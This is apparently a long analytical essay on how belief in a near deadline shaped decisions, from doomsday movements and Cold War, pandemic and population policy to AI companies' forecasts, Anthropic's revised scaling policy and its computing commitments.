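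The causes of the cattle-killing are still disputed. Governor George Grey accused the chiefs of plotting a war, while many Xhosa accuse Grey of tricking their ancestors. In *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life*, Kros (2022) summarises Peires's view that Grey belonged to a system that drove people to desperate measures, and that he then exploited the famine. Kros also reports that the historian Helen Bradford wants more attention given to Nongqawuse and to the criticism of Xhosa society in the prophecies. In eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, the historian JJ Klaas argues that people were also trying to stop the cattle disease. If so, some may have killed their animals without expecting the dead to rise.

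Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement founded by Shoko Asahara in the 1980s, expected a catastrophic world war before the end of the century. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer working on a case against the group, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges in another case, and eight people died. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring at least a thousand. The movement had thousands of followers, but only about ten took part in the subway attack, and the group maintains that ordinary members knew nothing about it.

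Scholars disagree about how much the prophecy explains. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that Asahara wanted to bring about the Armageddon he had predicted. Ian Reader, who studies Japanese religion, puts more weight on coercion inside the group and its conflicts with outsiders. The targets give Reader's view some support, because each of these crimes also served an immediate purpose: first to stop a lawsuit, then to get rid of judges, and finally to disrupt a police investigation. Expecting the end of the world may have helped the members justify crimes they already had other reasons to commit.

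### Who causes the end, and who is in the way

| Group | Who would bring about the end | What people could do about it | What acting on the belief cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping's followers | God, on a fixed day | Believe, and warn others | Their own time and money |
| Millerites | God, on a fixed day | Believe, and warn others | Property, for an unknown number |
| Xhosa believers | Spirits, once the living had obeyed | Kill all the cattle and stop planting | Their food supply, and attacks on unbelievers' herds |
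| Aum Shinrikyo | Nations at war | Prepare to survive it or, on Lifton's reading, start it | Other people's lives |

Believers who think God has fixed the date can prepare and warn others, but they gain nothing by attacking anyone. Those who think the outcome depends on what people do have a reason to act, and perhaps to force others to act. This fits the finding by Billet and colleagues that people who expect humans to cause the end support extreme measures more. The Xhosa and Aum cases also suggest that believers are more likely to turn on others when they can identify someone who is in the way. The Xhosa believers turned on neighbors who had kept their cattle, and Aum turned on a lawyer, judges and the police.

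Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when they differ in so much else. Aum had a leader with great control over his followers, and the Xhosa had recently lost a war and much of their wealth. Many people who believe that humans will cause a climate catastrophe never consider violence. Still, someone who thinks a few companies are about to build a lethal AGI, and that stopping them would save everyone, has a motive for drastic action that Camping's followers lacked.

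### Saving for a future that may not come

Many people have feared that the world might end within their lifetime, though few have expected it to end on a particular day. During the Cold War, the economist Joel Slemrod asked whether fear of nuclear war made people save less. In 1986 he reported that Americans had saved less when the Doomsday Clock, a measure of nuclear danger set by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was closer to midnight. In 1990 he compared rich countries and found that where the share of people who thought a world war was likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about four points lower. Slemrod and Bruce Russett later found a similar pattern among individual Americans.

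The comparison between countries shows an effect in a plausible direction, but its size is suspiciously large. If only the extra 10% of people who called war likely changed their behavior, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut their saving by 40% of their income to lower the national saving rate by four points. Either the fear also affected many people who did not call war likely, or the countries differed in other ways that affected saving.

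Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied similar reasoning to AI in 2023. In a standard model, the real interest rate is roughly r = ρ + h + γg, where ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%. If people instead expect AGI to bring growth of 10% a year, the rate rises to 11%. In both cases people want to spend more now, so borrowers must offer higher rates to get them to save. Chow and colleagues saw no such rise in long-term interest rates and concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

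Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, although the model predicts a rise if a release makes either extinction or explosive growth seem more likely. Investors may have thought extreme outcomes had become less likely, or they may have expected slower growth. These results are weak evidence about people with very short timelines, who may own too small a share of the world's wealth to move bond prices.

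Someone with a short timeline should not necessarily save less. Caleb Maresca has pointed out that if AI replaces human labor and wealth determines who benefits, people have a reason to build up wealth beforehand. Suppose an engineer gives extinction a 20% chance and otherwise expects her wages to disappear and her investments to become far more valuable. She might save more than a colleague who expects nothing unusual. It would therefore be hard to infer her timeline from her savings, and even harder to infer how dangerous she thinks AGI is.

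Repeating the 2011 experiment with AI forecasters would not help either. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 15% chance each year of making money worthless would put the risk over four weeks at about 1.2%. That should raise the smallest delayed payment they would accept from $7 to only about $7.09. For a payment delayed ten years, the risk is about 80%, and they should demand roughly five times as much as someone who sees no such risk.

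In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if that had not happened. If Yudkowsky discounted future money by 2% a year, leaving aside the risk of doom, he stood to gain only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35%. But with so little money at stake, either man might have taken the bet just to make a point.

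### Are AI forecasters an apocalyptic movement?

There are good reasons to treat AI forecasts differently from failed prophecies, although some critics dismiss warnings about AI as the latest in a long series of them. Camping derived his date from the Bible, by adding 7,000 years to his date for Noah's flood, and said there was no longer any question about it. Nothing that happened before 21 May could have changed the calculation. AI forecasters rely on measurements such as METR's time horizons and publish probabilities spread over many years. They also revise their forecasts in both directions before a deadline passes, as Kokotajlo did when he moved his later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Forecasters lose credibility if they claim certainty and turn out to be wrong, whereas Camping's followers had a religious reason to be certain.

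Levy thinks our fondness for stories about the end of the world is a reason for some caution, but not for dismissing every warning. He judges warnings by the quality of the evidence and by whether the people giving them act as if they believe them. In his view, climate scientists do well on both counts, while it is probably too soon to judge the experts who predict an AI catastrophe. But Camping's followers would have passed the test of behavior even though they were wrong, so behavior can only show that a belief is sincere.

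The lack of a fixed date also has a disadvantage, because it makes forecasts harder to disprove. Camping's prediction was proved wrong as soon as the day passed, but a forecast that gives AGI a 25% chance by September 2028 would not be proved wrong if AGI hadn't arrived by October. Scoring many forecasts together, as Todd did, partly solves this problem. This works for timelines, which forecasters can check against benchmarks, but much less well for the claim that AGI would be catastrophic, which depends more on argument.

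People with short AGI timelines and Family Radio followers also protect their beliefs in somewhat similar ways. Augenblick and colleagues note that many Family Radio followers admitted they might have been wrong about the date but remained sure that Judgment would come. The researchers compare this to how scientists keep a central theory and revise the assumptions around it. Such a revision is more convincing when it leads to new predictions that could fail. If AGI does not arrive when forecasters expect it, they should be able to say what they got wrong and what they now expect instead. People with short timelines also tend to read the same analyses and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

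Comparisons with famous doomsday groups can also mislead because people remember these groups for doing something extreme, and later accounts often exaggerate what they did. According to Land, a textbook published in 1994 added that some Millerites had bought their white robes on credit, expecting never to pay. Groups that waited quietly and went home attract much less attention. Levy cites a poll from May 2012 in which 8% of people around the world named that December as the date of the apocalypse, yet hardly any seem to have taken out loans they expected never to repay. In 2011 the Seventh-day Adventist Church had about 16 million members who expected Christ's imminent return. Any estimate of how often such a belief leads to violence has to include them as well as Aum Shinrikyo.

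## How have governments decided when they thought time was running out?

Camping's followers mostly risked their own money, but a government that believes in a deadline can start a war, vaccinate a nation or limit the size of families. In five well-known cases, officials thought they would soon lose their chance to act, and each time they had a less drastic option.

| Case | Deadline officials believed in | How good the forecast was | More reversible option | What they did |
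|---|---|---|---|---|
| US debate on preventive war, 1945–54 | Soviet bombs could cripple the United States by about 1954 | Roughly right about the bombs, but no attack came | Rearm and deter | Rejected war and rearmed |
| Atomic bomb project, 1939–45 | Germany might build a bomb first | Wrong | Stop, or build a bomb without using it on a city | Finished the bomb and used it on Japan |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Soviet missiles would soon be ready to fire | Right | Blockade | Chose the blockade |
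| US swine flu vaccination, 1976 | A pandemic might come by winter | No pandemic came | Make the vaccine and store it | Vaccinated over 40 million people |
| China's one-child policy, from 1980 | The population would soon outgrow the economy | Right about growth to 2000, but birth rates were already falling fast | A milder birth campaign | Kept the policy for 35 years |

### Fighting the Soviet Union while it was weak

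Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Americans expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually, and some saw this as a reason to go to war before it could retaliate with its own. According to the historian Gentile, the idea became widespread and influenced postwar planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of attacking first.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American experts had predicted. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper from April 1950, warned that the Soviets would be capable of a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. The Council expected their stockpile to grow from 10–20 bombs in mid-1950 to 200 in mid-1954, and the drafters called the day it reached 200 a "critical date". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*,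 they chose that number because they guessed that 40 to 60% of Soviet bombs would reach their targets, so 200 bombs would mean about 100 hits on the United States.

They were nearly right about the stockpile, which later estimates put at about 150 bombs in 1954 and 200 in 1955. In 1950 some officials spoke publicly in favor of attacking first. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should consider starting a war of aggression for peace. Major General Orvil Anderson lost his command after saying he would carry out an attack if ordered to. Time's *Background For War* reported that President Truman had muffled official discussion of preventive war, but that ordinary Americans kept talking about it.

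Political scientists explain some wars by arguing that a state that expects to become weaker than a rival may prefer to fight before that happens. But the case for fighting now depends on how likely a later war is, as well as on when the state will fall behind. Let L₁ be the expected losses in a war fought now, L₂ the losses in a war fought later, and q the chance of war if the state waits. Fighting now reduces expected losses only if L₁ < q × L₂. If the later war would be three times as destructive, q has to be more than one in three. Officials could use the stockpile estimates to help judge L₂, but could learn very little about q from them.

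*NSC 68* warned that two large arsenals might be an "incitement to war", but it also predicted heavy losses if the United States went to war immediately. A military committee had concluded in 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country, and the National Security Council expected the bomb to open the way to victory only in a long war. The paper instead recommended a large build-up of forces and civil defense, which could make a later war less likely and less destructive without committing anyone to fighting.

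The idea of preventive war survived for several more years. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote privately that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war in late 1954. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"?* that the changing military balance still affected how much risk leaders would take. They were cautious in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and more willing to escalate the Korean War by 1953, when rearmament had restored their advantage. The spending on rearmament continued after both the Korean War and the critical date had passed.

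### The race against a German bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938, and the following year physicists who had fled Europe warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The Allies couldn't tell how far the Germans had got. If they had waited for proof, they might have been years behind, so even a modest chance of a German bomb was a good reason to start work on their own.

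Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb project by 1942. The Allies found strong evidence of this only in late 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence team, reached Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard the news from the head of the British scientists there, according to The New York Review of Books. Rotblat decided to leave, and he appears to have been the only scientist to leave for this reason. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why.

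Rotblat had long doubted that Germany could build an atomic bomb. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he kept working because he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. He resigned when there was no longer any chance of a German bomb.

Most of his colleagues carried on. CERN Courier describes a laboratory racing to assemble the bombs, where few people asked whether they should continue. Yet Germany was close to defeat, and Japan was widely known to lack the resources to make a bomb. Many scientists had begun to fear a postwar arms race instead.

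Senior officials may have stopped thinking of Germany as the target much earlier. Arjun Makhijani reports that they discussed Germany as the first target, and apparently rejected it, as early as May 1943. The scientists he interviewed did not remember discussing targets among themselves until well into 1945. By then officials had other reasons to finish the bomb, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. These may have been good reasons, but they were not why people like Rotblat had joined.

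The US government could have stopped work on the atomic bomb, or it could have built the bomb and decided separately how to use it. In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place. Officials chose to bomb cities without a demonstration first. Once a test had shown the world that the bomb worked, they could not have undone the invention, whatever they had chosen.

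### Six days in October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed nuclear-capable Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some might be ready to fire within days, and analysts estimated that the longer-range ones would be ready in six to eight weeks. Once missiles were ready, an American air strike might provoke a nuclear launch.

Accounts differ on how close Kennedy came to ordering an attack that day. According to an article in Time, he and his advisers agreed that they would have to bomb the missiles and invade. Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* describes a less definite plan, in which the Pentagon would study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department looked for ways to act without losing allies' support. This version comes from the editors of Kennedy's secret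 tapes, so it is probably closer to what happened.

By 19 October Kennedy preferred to begin with a blockade, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a massive strike without warning. According to History News Network, he told them that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets a clear opportunity to take Berlin, and that the NATO allies would blame the United States for losing it. Officials later said they had moral reasons too. They worried that a surprise attack would stain the country's record, according to Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Administration Considered and Rejected Surprise Attack on Cuba*.

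Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but he could still order an air strike if it failed. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The forecast was accurate. By 27 October the CIA believed that all the medium-range missile sites were operational. The deadline for a safer air strike had therefore passed during the blockade, but the two sides still reached a settlement. Kennedy had time to deliberate because his government kept the discovery of the missiles secret for six days. That December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours.

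Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion force. Americans learned of them only decades later, and no amount of deliberation that week would have revealed them. This is one of the best arguments for reversible steps. They offer some protection against dangers that nobody has thought of, which even careful analysis of an irreversible step cannot take into account.

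The blockade was dangerous as well. American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, calls it a scandal that the two governments came to the brink of nuclear war over relatively minor gains. If he is right, Kennedy's advisers should have thought harder about leaving the missiles alone, an option they quickly dismissed as humiliating. A blockade looks moderate when the alternative is an air strike, but less so when doing nothing is also an option.

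### Two weeks to decide on a vaccine

In February 1976 an Army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. About a dozen other recruits fell ill with it, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. No one found it spreading among people anywhere else. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next.

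Many experts already expected a pandemic. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just pointed out that pandemics had arrived every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. This pattern was based on only two intervals, and it implied that the next pandemic would come in 1979.

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met to advise the government. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not share their numbers with each other. Hardly anyone expected a repeat of 1918. Someone who gave a pandemic a 2% chance of happening, and a 2% chance of being that severe if it did, would put the chance of another 1918 at 1 in 2,500.

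Three days later David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Five days earlier the risk had been considered small, and nobody had yet found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix.

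Sencer's memo presented the choice as "go or no go" and gave the government about two weeks to decide. The deadline was partly real. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), in which Sencer and a former colleague defend the program, explains that manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, they would need several months to start again.

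But the roosters affected only when companies had to start making the vaccine, not when people had to receive it. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, asked what evidence would lead officials to store the vaccine instead of using it. Neustadt and Fineberg report that nobody answered him. CDC staff had already dismissed storing it, because a shot takes two weeks to work and air travel could spread the flu across the country faster than that. A White House aide who suggested storing it heard the same objection. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

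President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate everyone against swine flu. Problems with children's dosages and legal liability delayed the first shots until 1 October, which gave officials six months to reconsider. They found almost no cases in that time. But Ford's advisers had told him only that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown, and they could still say that in August. If they had started with a numerical estimate, such as 10%, somebody might have asked whether the lack of cases should change it.

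More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the program. Doctors had begun to see Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, in people who had recently had the shot. Schonberger, Bregman and colleagues (1979), in *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, counted 532 such patients and estimated that the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. That rate implies about 400 cases, fewer than 532 because some of those patients would have fallen ill anyway. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, or about 20 people, while *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives a reported total of 25 deaths. The risk of the syndrome from later flu vaccines has been much lower, at an estimated one to three cases per million vaccinations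 according to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*

Sencer and Millar still think the government was right to put the protection of the public first, and simple arithmetic gives them some support. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccination would have saved half of them. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, vaccinating everyone would have saved 500 lives on average and killed about 20 people. The vaccine would have been expected to kill more people than it saved only if the chance was below 0.08%.

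But that calculation compares vaccination with doing nothing. If storing the vaccine and using it only once an outbreak began would have saved 12,500 people instead of 25,000, then vaccinating early would have saved only 12,500 more people in a pandemic. It would have been worth 20 deaths only if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.16%. In March, the experts' lowest estimates were around 2%, well above that threshold. By the autumn, after months without an outbreak, the chance was much less clearly above it, and nobody had agreed on a point at which to stop.

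The government also lost credibility. Sencer lost his job within weeks of the suspension, and when the next administration proposed a permanent flu program, some members of Congress scoffed that it came from the people behind swine flu. Someone who warns about AGI too early may find it harder to be taken seriously later.

### A population target for the year 2000

In 1980 China's leaders decided to limit nearly all couples to one child. They wanted to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000, and a very large generation was about to reach marrying age. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (Greenhalgh 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, although Americans often attributed the policy to communist repression.

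Song Jian, a missile scientist, was the main link between the Club of Rome and China's one-child policy. The Club, an international group, had sponsored computer models in the early 1970s in which growth in population and industry ended in collapse. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified this work between 1978 and 1980, then persuaded China's leadership that one child for everyone was the scientific solution. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) adds that China had renewed faith in empirical methods at the time, and that Song had the support of Mao's trusted science adviser. Law & Liberty reports that advisers who urged a different course lost to a small group of aerospace engineers who knew nothing about population studies.

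Long-range population projections are very sensitive to the birth rate. A population with low child mortality roughly replaces itself if women have 2.1 children on average. If they have three, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the last, and after four generations it is about four times as large. But the average in China had fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979, under a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and smaller families. Anyone who projected the current rate forward for a century was ignoring the most important recent trend.

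The nearer deadline was more realistic. So many young people were about to have children that the population was bound to keep growing for decades. It reached about 1.27 billion in 2000 despite the policy. The leaders could have continued the existing campaign, which was already coercive in places, or allowed two children with a long gap between them. Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, tried the two-child option from 1985, and researchers still disagree about how well it worked.

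The national policy did enormous harm. Officials carried out about 20 million sterilizations in 1983 alone, many of them on people who had been pressured to agree. The government soon allowed many rural couples a second child but kept the one-child limit for most city dwellers until the end of 2015. By the early 1990s women were having too few children to replace the population. Yet Marketplace (2010) reported that the government still planned to keep the policy for several more years, although many couples no longer wanted two children. Repealing the limit did nothing for people who were by then too old to have the children they had wanted, and it has not brought the birth rate back up. The population has been shrinking since 2022.

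### Which part of the decision has the deadline?

In several of these cases, officials faced a real deadline for one decision and treated it as a deadline for others. The U.S. government had to order flu vaccine in March 1976 but could have waited to inject it. The Allies had to begin research on the bomb early to be sure of building it before Germany did, but they could decide much later whether to finish it or use it. In the Cuban missile crisis, the date the missiles would be ready mattered for an air strike but hardly at all for a blockade.

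Neustadt and Fineberg conclude from this that officials should work out a separate deadline for each decision and write down the assumptions behind it. They also want officials to answer Alexander's question in advance, by stating what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. A government that expects AGI in three years and is considering a pause might need to start work now on ways to check that companies and rival states are complying, because inspectors and equipment take years to prepare. It would not have to order the pause at the same time.

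The cases also suggest that governments are more reluctant to take drastic steps when the other side can retaliate. American leaders rejected a preventive war and a surprise air strike, both of which the Soviet Union could have answered with force. The options officials adopted looked more like precautions, at least at first, and the people they harmed had no comparable way to retaliate. If this pattern is general, officials are likely to scrutinize an attack on a foreign data center far more closely than a decision to build something dangerous before a rival does.

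Extra time helped when officials used it to look for alternatives. Kennedy's advisers had six days and came up with a better plan than the one they started with. Ford's had more than six months, but they used it to overcome obstacles to a plan they had already chosen. Ford had also announced the program himself in front of the cameras, and Sencer and Millar think this made the program harder to change or stop.

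A program can easily continue after the forecast behind it no longer holds. The bomb project went on without a German rival, and China limited births long after the birth rate had collapsed. Programs last because people's jobs, budgets and reputations come to depend on them, and because supporters can usually find new reasons to keep them. The swine flu program ended sooner, but mainly because of a vaccine side effect. By then, officials had vaccinated tens of millions of people against a disease that almost nobody had.

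### How time pressure affects judgment

Researchers have studied whether leaders think worse when time is short in an international crisis. Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens important goals, leaves little time to respond and comes as a surprise. The political scientist Ole Holsti tested several effects of stress in *The 1914 Case* (1965), a study of messages between European leaders in the weeks before the First World War. He coded what the leaders wrote about time and the choices open to each side. As the crisis worsened, they became more preoccupied with time. They also tended to think that their own country had no choice while its enemies still had several.

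If every government believes this, each will expect the others to back down. Military timetables made matters worse, because a country that mobilized a few days late might lose the opening battles. Germany's generals also thought their long-term chances of winning a war were shrinking, because Russia was expanding its army and railways under plans due for completion around 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that "the sooner the better". Historians disagree about how much this mattered in July 1914. Germany is still an important counterexample to the American debate of the early 1950s, since its government feared the future and did go to war.

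Holsti later compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972). Kennedy's advisers were under great stress too, but they deliberately slowed events down and tried to leave Khrushchev a way out. This suggests leaders can resist the effects of time pressure if they know about them. But the comparison can't show that better deliberation kept the peace, because in 1962 there were two main powers instead of five, and both knew a war could destroy them.

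It is also unclear how much of this research applies to AGI. Leaders in 1914 and 1962 had only days to decide and slept very little. A minister who expects AGI in three years has time to commission studies and consult allies, a situation more like the one that produced *NSC 68*. The findings about stress would be more relevant if a government suddenly learned that a rival was weeks away from superintelligence.

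### Famous cases and the benefit of hindsight

Five cases are too few to show how often short deadlines lead to bad decisions. Hermann (1969) complained that most studies of single crises provide little help in understanding later ones. These five are also unrepresentative, because people remember them for something dramatic that happened or nearly did. If officials had stored a vaccine and never needed it, their decision would not have inspired a famous book. If an American president had started a preventive war in 1950, historians would probably say the pressure of the closing window was irresistible.

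Hindsight also makes caution look better than it was. No swine flu pandemic came, but that does not prove the March 1976 estimate of 2% was too high, since an event with a 2% chance fails to happen 49 times out of 50. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but nobody knows how likely one was. If they avoided it by luck, the success of Kennedy's blockade teaches us less than it would if the blockade was safe.

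In other cases governments have waited too long. In March 2020 COVID-19 infections were doubling every few days in much of Europe, so a government that spent a week gathering evidence could face several times as many cases by the end. Kennedy also ran a risk by waiting, because the missile sites in Cuba were becoming operational while he gave the blockade time to work.

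## What have AI companies done in the belief that AGI is near?

The Allies started work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. OpenAI's founders had a similar reason for building AGI, but didn't claim it was close. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. When OpenAI launched that December, its founders wrote that it was "hard to predict" when human-level AI would come within reach.

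In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The two companies are still competing, which OpenAI could defend by saying that it doesn't share Anthropic's forecast or that the charter left the details to later agreements.

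The forecasts became shorter and more confident over time. In March 2023 Anthropic thought AI might begin to have effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution in the coming decade. In October 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He had also argued in 2023 that AGI would be safest if it came soon and then improved slowly, partly because computing hardware would accumulate during a long wait and make a sudden jump in capability more likely. This is a reason to build AGI sooner, whatever date was forecast.

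OpenAI's case for building AGI is older than its leaders' belief that AGI is near. The case depends on the claim that somebody will build AGI anyway. The expected date matters because a near one rules out alternatives. If AGI were thirty years away, a worried founder could work on a treaty instead of starting a company.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise to stop

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without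 safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also promised to delete the weights of such a model if it could not secure them any other way.

Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations alone. It now promises to delay development in two situations:

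- it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up;
- every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures.

Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when keeping a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice. That situation may be near. A model counts as highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. METR's October estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate would put the company close to that threshold.

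Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. According to Futurism, he told TIME that with AI advancing so quickly, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

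None of these reasons depends on a date for AGI, but the speed of progress matters to several of them. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Slower progress would also have given governments more time to act. Investors' interests are another possible explanation, since Anthropic was raising enormous sums and an unconditional promise to halt could have cost investors a great deal. Anthropic did not give this as a reason, and the timing of the fundraising is only weak evidence for it.

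The old promise already had an exception. A footnote to Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic didn't use this exception. It wrote in Version 3.0 that the situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise based on what it expected its rivals to do.

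Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy often, and had reached Version 3.4 by 8 July, so it could easily restore the old wording. Regaining people's trust in that wording would be much harder. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, and asks how far this amounts to breaking promises. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. If Karnofsky is right, the change may have improved the policy, but people who joined Anthropic because of the pledge have already spent years working there.

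### $900 billion of computing

Anthropic listed about $800 billion in future commitments when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026). In a filing on 2 November, it put the total at about $895 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing.

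Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) describes seven Anthropic contracts worth $630 billion in total, of which 70% by value are non-cancellable. Anthropic must therefore pay about $441 billion even if it never uses the capacity. Other contracts are easier to leave. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Anthropic and SpaceX can each end their agreement, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice.

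The contracts may show that Anthropic's leaders expect AGI soon, but ordinary commercial optimism could justify the same spending, even to an executive who thought AGI was impossible. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year from 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Revenue would have to rise by about 56% to cover the average annual payment, and by more to cover the company's other expenses. It had just risen by about 47% in a single quarter.

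The length of the contracts doesn't settle the question either. About half the money falls due after 2030, which suits a company that expects decades of steady growth. But a company that expected AGI to transform the economy by 2028 might not care what it owed in 2040, and would accept long obligations to get computing power now. Suppliers also had reasons to want these deals. InterCapital reports that Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services.

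Whatever the motive, the contracts make a long pause more expensive. The bill for the coming year averages almost $1.4 billion a week. During a short pause in training, Anthropic could use the spare capacity to serve customers. If it paused for a year while its rivals released better models, it would have to pay rising bills by selling an ageing product. Tully reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive for a while, but its shareholders would probably object long before the money ran out.

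### Who publishes model weights?

Publishing model weights is the least reversible step AI companies regularly take, and short timelines often seem to make them more cautious about it. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI pulls brakes on open weight AI model* reports that OpenAI twice postponed releasing an open-weight model, the second time for further safety tests. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

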